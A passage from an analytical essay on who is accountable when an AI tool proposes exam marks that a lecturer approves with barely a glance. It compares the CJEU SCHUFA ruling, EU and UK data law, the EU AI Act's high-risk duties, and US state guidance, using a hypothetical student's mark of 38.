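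The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) didn't accept this. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) treats calculating a score as an automated decision in itself if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges explained that, on a narrower reading, the agency would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had reached the score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the same kind of accountability gap, which the court closed here by treating the calculation of the score as the decision.

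If the student's university were in Germany, the dispute would be about whether the lecturer drew strongly on the 38. Losing her place affects her significantly, and the same court held in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers are personal data. If the lecturer approved 118 of 120 marks unchanged in two hours, the university would struggle to deny that he relied strongly on the tool. The rate of agreement isn't enough by itself, though, because a lecturer who read every script carefully might also leave 118 marks alone if the tool was good. OQ's lenders had only the score to show how likely she was to repay, but the lecturer also had the script, so a court would need to know whether he judged it independently.

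If the mark of 38 counts as an automated decision, the university needs one of the exceptions. It is hard to claim that AI marking is necessary when universities marked by hand for centuries. Consent is doubtful if students who refuse can't get a degree, so the university would probably need a law that authorised AI marking. Schools have a further difficulty, because the preamble to the GDPR advises against making such decisions about children.

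The ruling also makes some older defences less convincing. In 2020 Ofqual said that its grading model involved no automated decisions because teachers and exam board staff took part. But most students' grades followed from the model's quotas and their place in the ranking.

The right to an explanation has expanded too. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The explanation must let her understand the decision and challenge it. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from the CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, adds that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that if it claims trade secrecy, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests. The Houston judge, by contrast, let the vendor keep its secrecy.

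A marking vendor could explain in general terms that its model predicts the marks examiners would give, but that wouldn't help the student challenge her 38. She would need to know what in her answer lowered the mark. If the vendor can't say, the easiest way to find out is for an examiner to read the script.

### The British change

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. They largely limit the ban on automated decisions to those that rely on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An essay about the student's own illness might count as sensitive data. For other automated decisions, the organisation must tell people about them and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

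These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't settle how much involvement is meaningful, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

If nobody has looked at a student's script, she can demand that a person look at it. Perversely, she loses that right if a lecturer skimmed the script for a minute and a court accepts that as meaningful, although the skim gave her very little of what the right was meant to provide. A rule that gave every student a human reading on request, whatever had happened before, would avoid this.

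Both the complaints rules and the data rules therefore give a British university a reason to say that the lecturer decided the mark. If he did, the OIA can't question the mark and the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply. The university's case then depends on his signature. If he signed without reading, the university can say that he misled it, and he becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish warned about. The university could prevent this by recording how much time it gave him, but it might then lose both protections.

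### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the company that supplies a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems. In education, these are systems meant to decide admissions or assign people to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect prohibited behaviour during tests. The marking tool is plainly on this list, and a tutoring system that tests pupils to choose their next exercise may be too. An AI detector that a lecturer runs on coursework may not be, because coursework isn't a test. The Act separately bans systems that infer emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons.

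The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that checks marks a teacher has already given and flags departures from the teacher's usual pattern. A department that used AI only in this way might have far fewer duties, provided the tool didn't also profile students.

For the marking tool, the main duties divide as follows.

| | Vendor (provider) | University or school (deployer) |
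|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need |
| Records | Document the system and build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Explanation | Supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | Tell students that the system is being used, and explain its role in a decision if an affected student asks |

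Public bodies must assess a system's likely effect on people's rights before they first use it. A university that puts its own name on a tool, or changes it substantially, takes on the vendor's duties.

The requirement to support the people who oversee a system is the most useful part of the Act for the lecturer. If support includes time, a university that gives him two hours for 120 scripts has broken its duty and can't hold him solely responsible for the failure. But the Act doesn't mention time, so regulators or courts would have to interpret support as including it. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. A university that kept them only that long would delete them while a complaint on the OIA's timetable was still open.

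The AI Act gives the student a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a new mark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act goes further for cars by requiring an authorised company to answer for how the vehicle drives. The AI Act makes vendors and universities answer for following procedures, and both could follow them while the student still got 38. Fines for a large company can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether public bodies, which include most universities, can be fined.

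These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them for education to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it is probably delayed too. Students who sit exams in summer 2027 will have to rely on data protection law.

### Advice without names in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of either EU law, so schools have to rely mostly on legally non-binding advice from state education departments. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Academic integrity and data privacy each appear in 97 per cent of the documents, and advice on evaluating vendors appears in 83 per cent. Only 22 per cent address students directly. Five states credited students with helping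 to write the guidance, and none credited parents.

Memon and colleagues found that the guidance rarely makes clear who should carry out each task when a school buys, introduces or evaluates an AI tool. Oklahoma gives the job of developing policy to "District Technology Teams", but doesn't specify which members are accountable. Alabama does better because its template for school districts includes a register of AI systems that break the rules, with the names and roles of the people responsible for reducing the risk.

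Accountability wasn't one of the topics the researchers counted, so this finding comes from their reading of the documents, not from a tally. Their coding recorded only whether a document covered a topic, so a sentence on vendors counted as much as a chapter. They also acknowledge that districts can adapt vague guidance and that detailed rules could overburden them. One of the researchers helped write Washington's guidance, which is among the guidance other states cite most. Still, a district can adapt a rule and also write down who is in charge of it, as Alabama's template shows.

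Most of these documents would give little help to a pupil who wanted to contest a wrong mark. Federal privacy law lets families correct a grade that a school has recorded wrongly, but not argue that the work deserved a better one. Students at public universities can sometimes claim a breach of due process, as Houston's teachers did. Judges are reluctant to review academic decisions, but in *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985) the Supreme Court left room for cases where a decision departs so far from accepted norms that those responsible can't have exercised professional judgement. A mark given to a script that nobody read is more likely to meet that standard than most academic decisions, but only a lawsuit would settle whether it does.

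### One mark under each set of rules

Each row of the table covers the case of the 38, signed after about a minute, as if the student were in the relevant country. The American row applies only if she is at school, because the state guidance doesn't cover universities.

| Rules | Who must explain | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student complaints, England and Wales | The university | The OIA, after the university's own appeal | Probably a re-mark, if nobody had judged the script |
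| GDPR, in the EU | The university | The student, then a data protection authority or court | Human review, and compensation if she can prove that a breach harmed her |
| Data law, UK | The university | The student, then the Information Commissioner's Office or a court | Human review, if the lecturer's involvement wasn't meaningful |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The university, using the vendor's information | The student, or a regulator if she complains | An explanation, and perhaps a penalty for breaking the rules |
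| State guidance, US | Usually nobody in particular | Unclear | Whatever the school's own appeal allows |

In the European rows, the university has to explain, even if the lecturer has to supply the facts. None of the remedies there requires a student to show that anyone was careless, although compensation requires a breach. So the student who got 31 when everyone had taken reasonable care could ask for the same review, because nobody had read her script either. These rules are close to what Kiener calls strict answerability, and they add the repair that his two conditions leave out. They still don't determine who deserves blame, which was not their purpose.

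Their main weakness is that the student has to act. In the survey Dickinson cites, only 8 per cent of students had heard of the OIA, and 36 per cent said their biggest barrier to complaining was doubt that it would change anything. A student who believes that a lecturer gave her a mark of 38 also has no reason to ask about automated decisions unless the university tells her otherwise.

### What appeals can and can't show

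Universities could use appeals to test whether the rules work, but the share of appeals that succeed would mislead them on its own. Suppose two universities each mark 4,000 scripts with the same tool and each give 80 badly wrong marks. At the first, 10 students appeal and 8 get a better mark, so the success rate is 80 per cent but only a tenth of the errors are corrected. At the second, 100 appeal and 40 get a better mark, so the success rate is 40 per cent but half the errors are corrected. Comparing only the success rates would wrongly suggest that the second university marked better and handled complaints worse.

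To see the difference, someone has to estimate the 80 by re-marking a random sample, as the Texas agency does with its written answers. The useful figure is the share of wrong marks the university corrected before the student lost anything it couldn't give back. A university should count errors it found itself as well as those students reported, because a good system would find many before anybody complained.

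The OIA received more than 4,000 complaints in 2025. If it recorded whether a tool had proposed the disputed mark and whether the marker could show that he had read the script, a few years of cases would show how often the term "academic judgement" was applied to marks that no person had decided.

Researchers could also use the start of the EU's duties in December 2027 as a rough experiment. They could measure how long lecturers spend on each script, and what share of planted errors they correct, before and after that date, with British universities as a comparison. If EU universities wrote longer policies while their lecturers went on approving marks at one a minute, the duty of oversight would have produced paperwork with someone's name on it. The law would have changed who decided the marks if lecturers got more time and corrected more errors.
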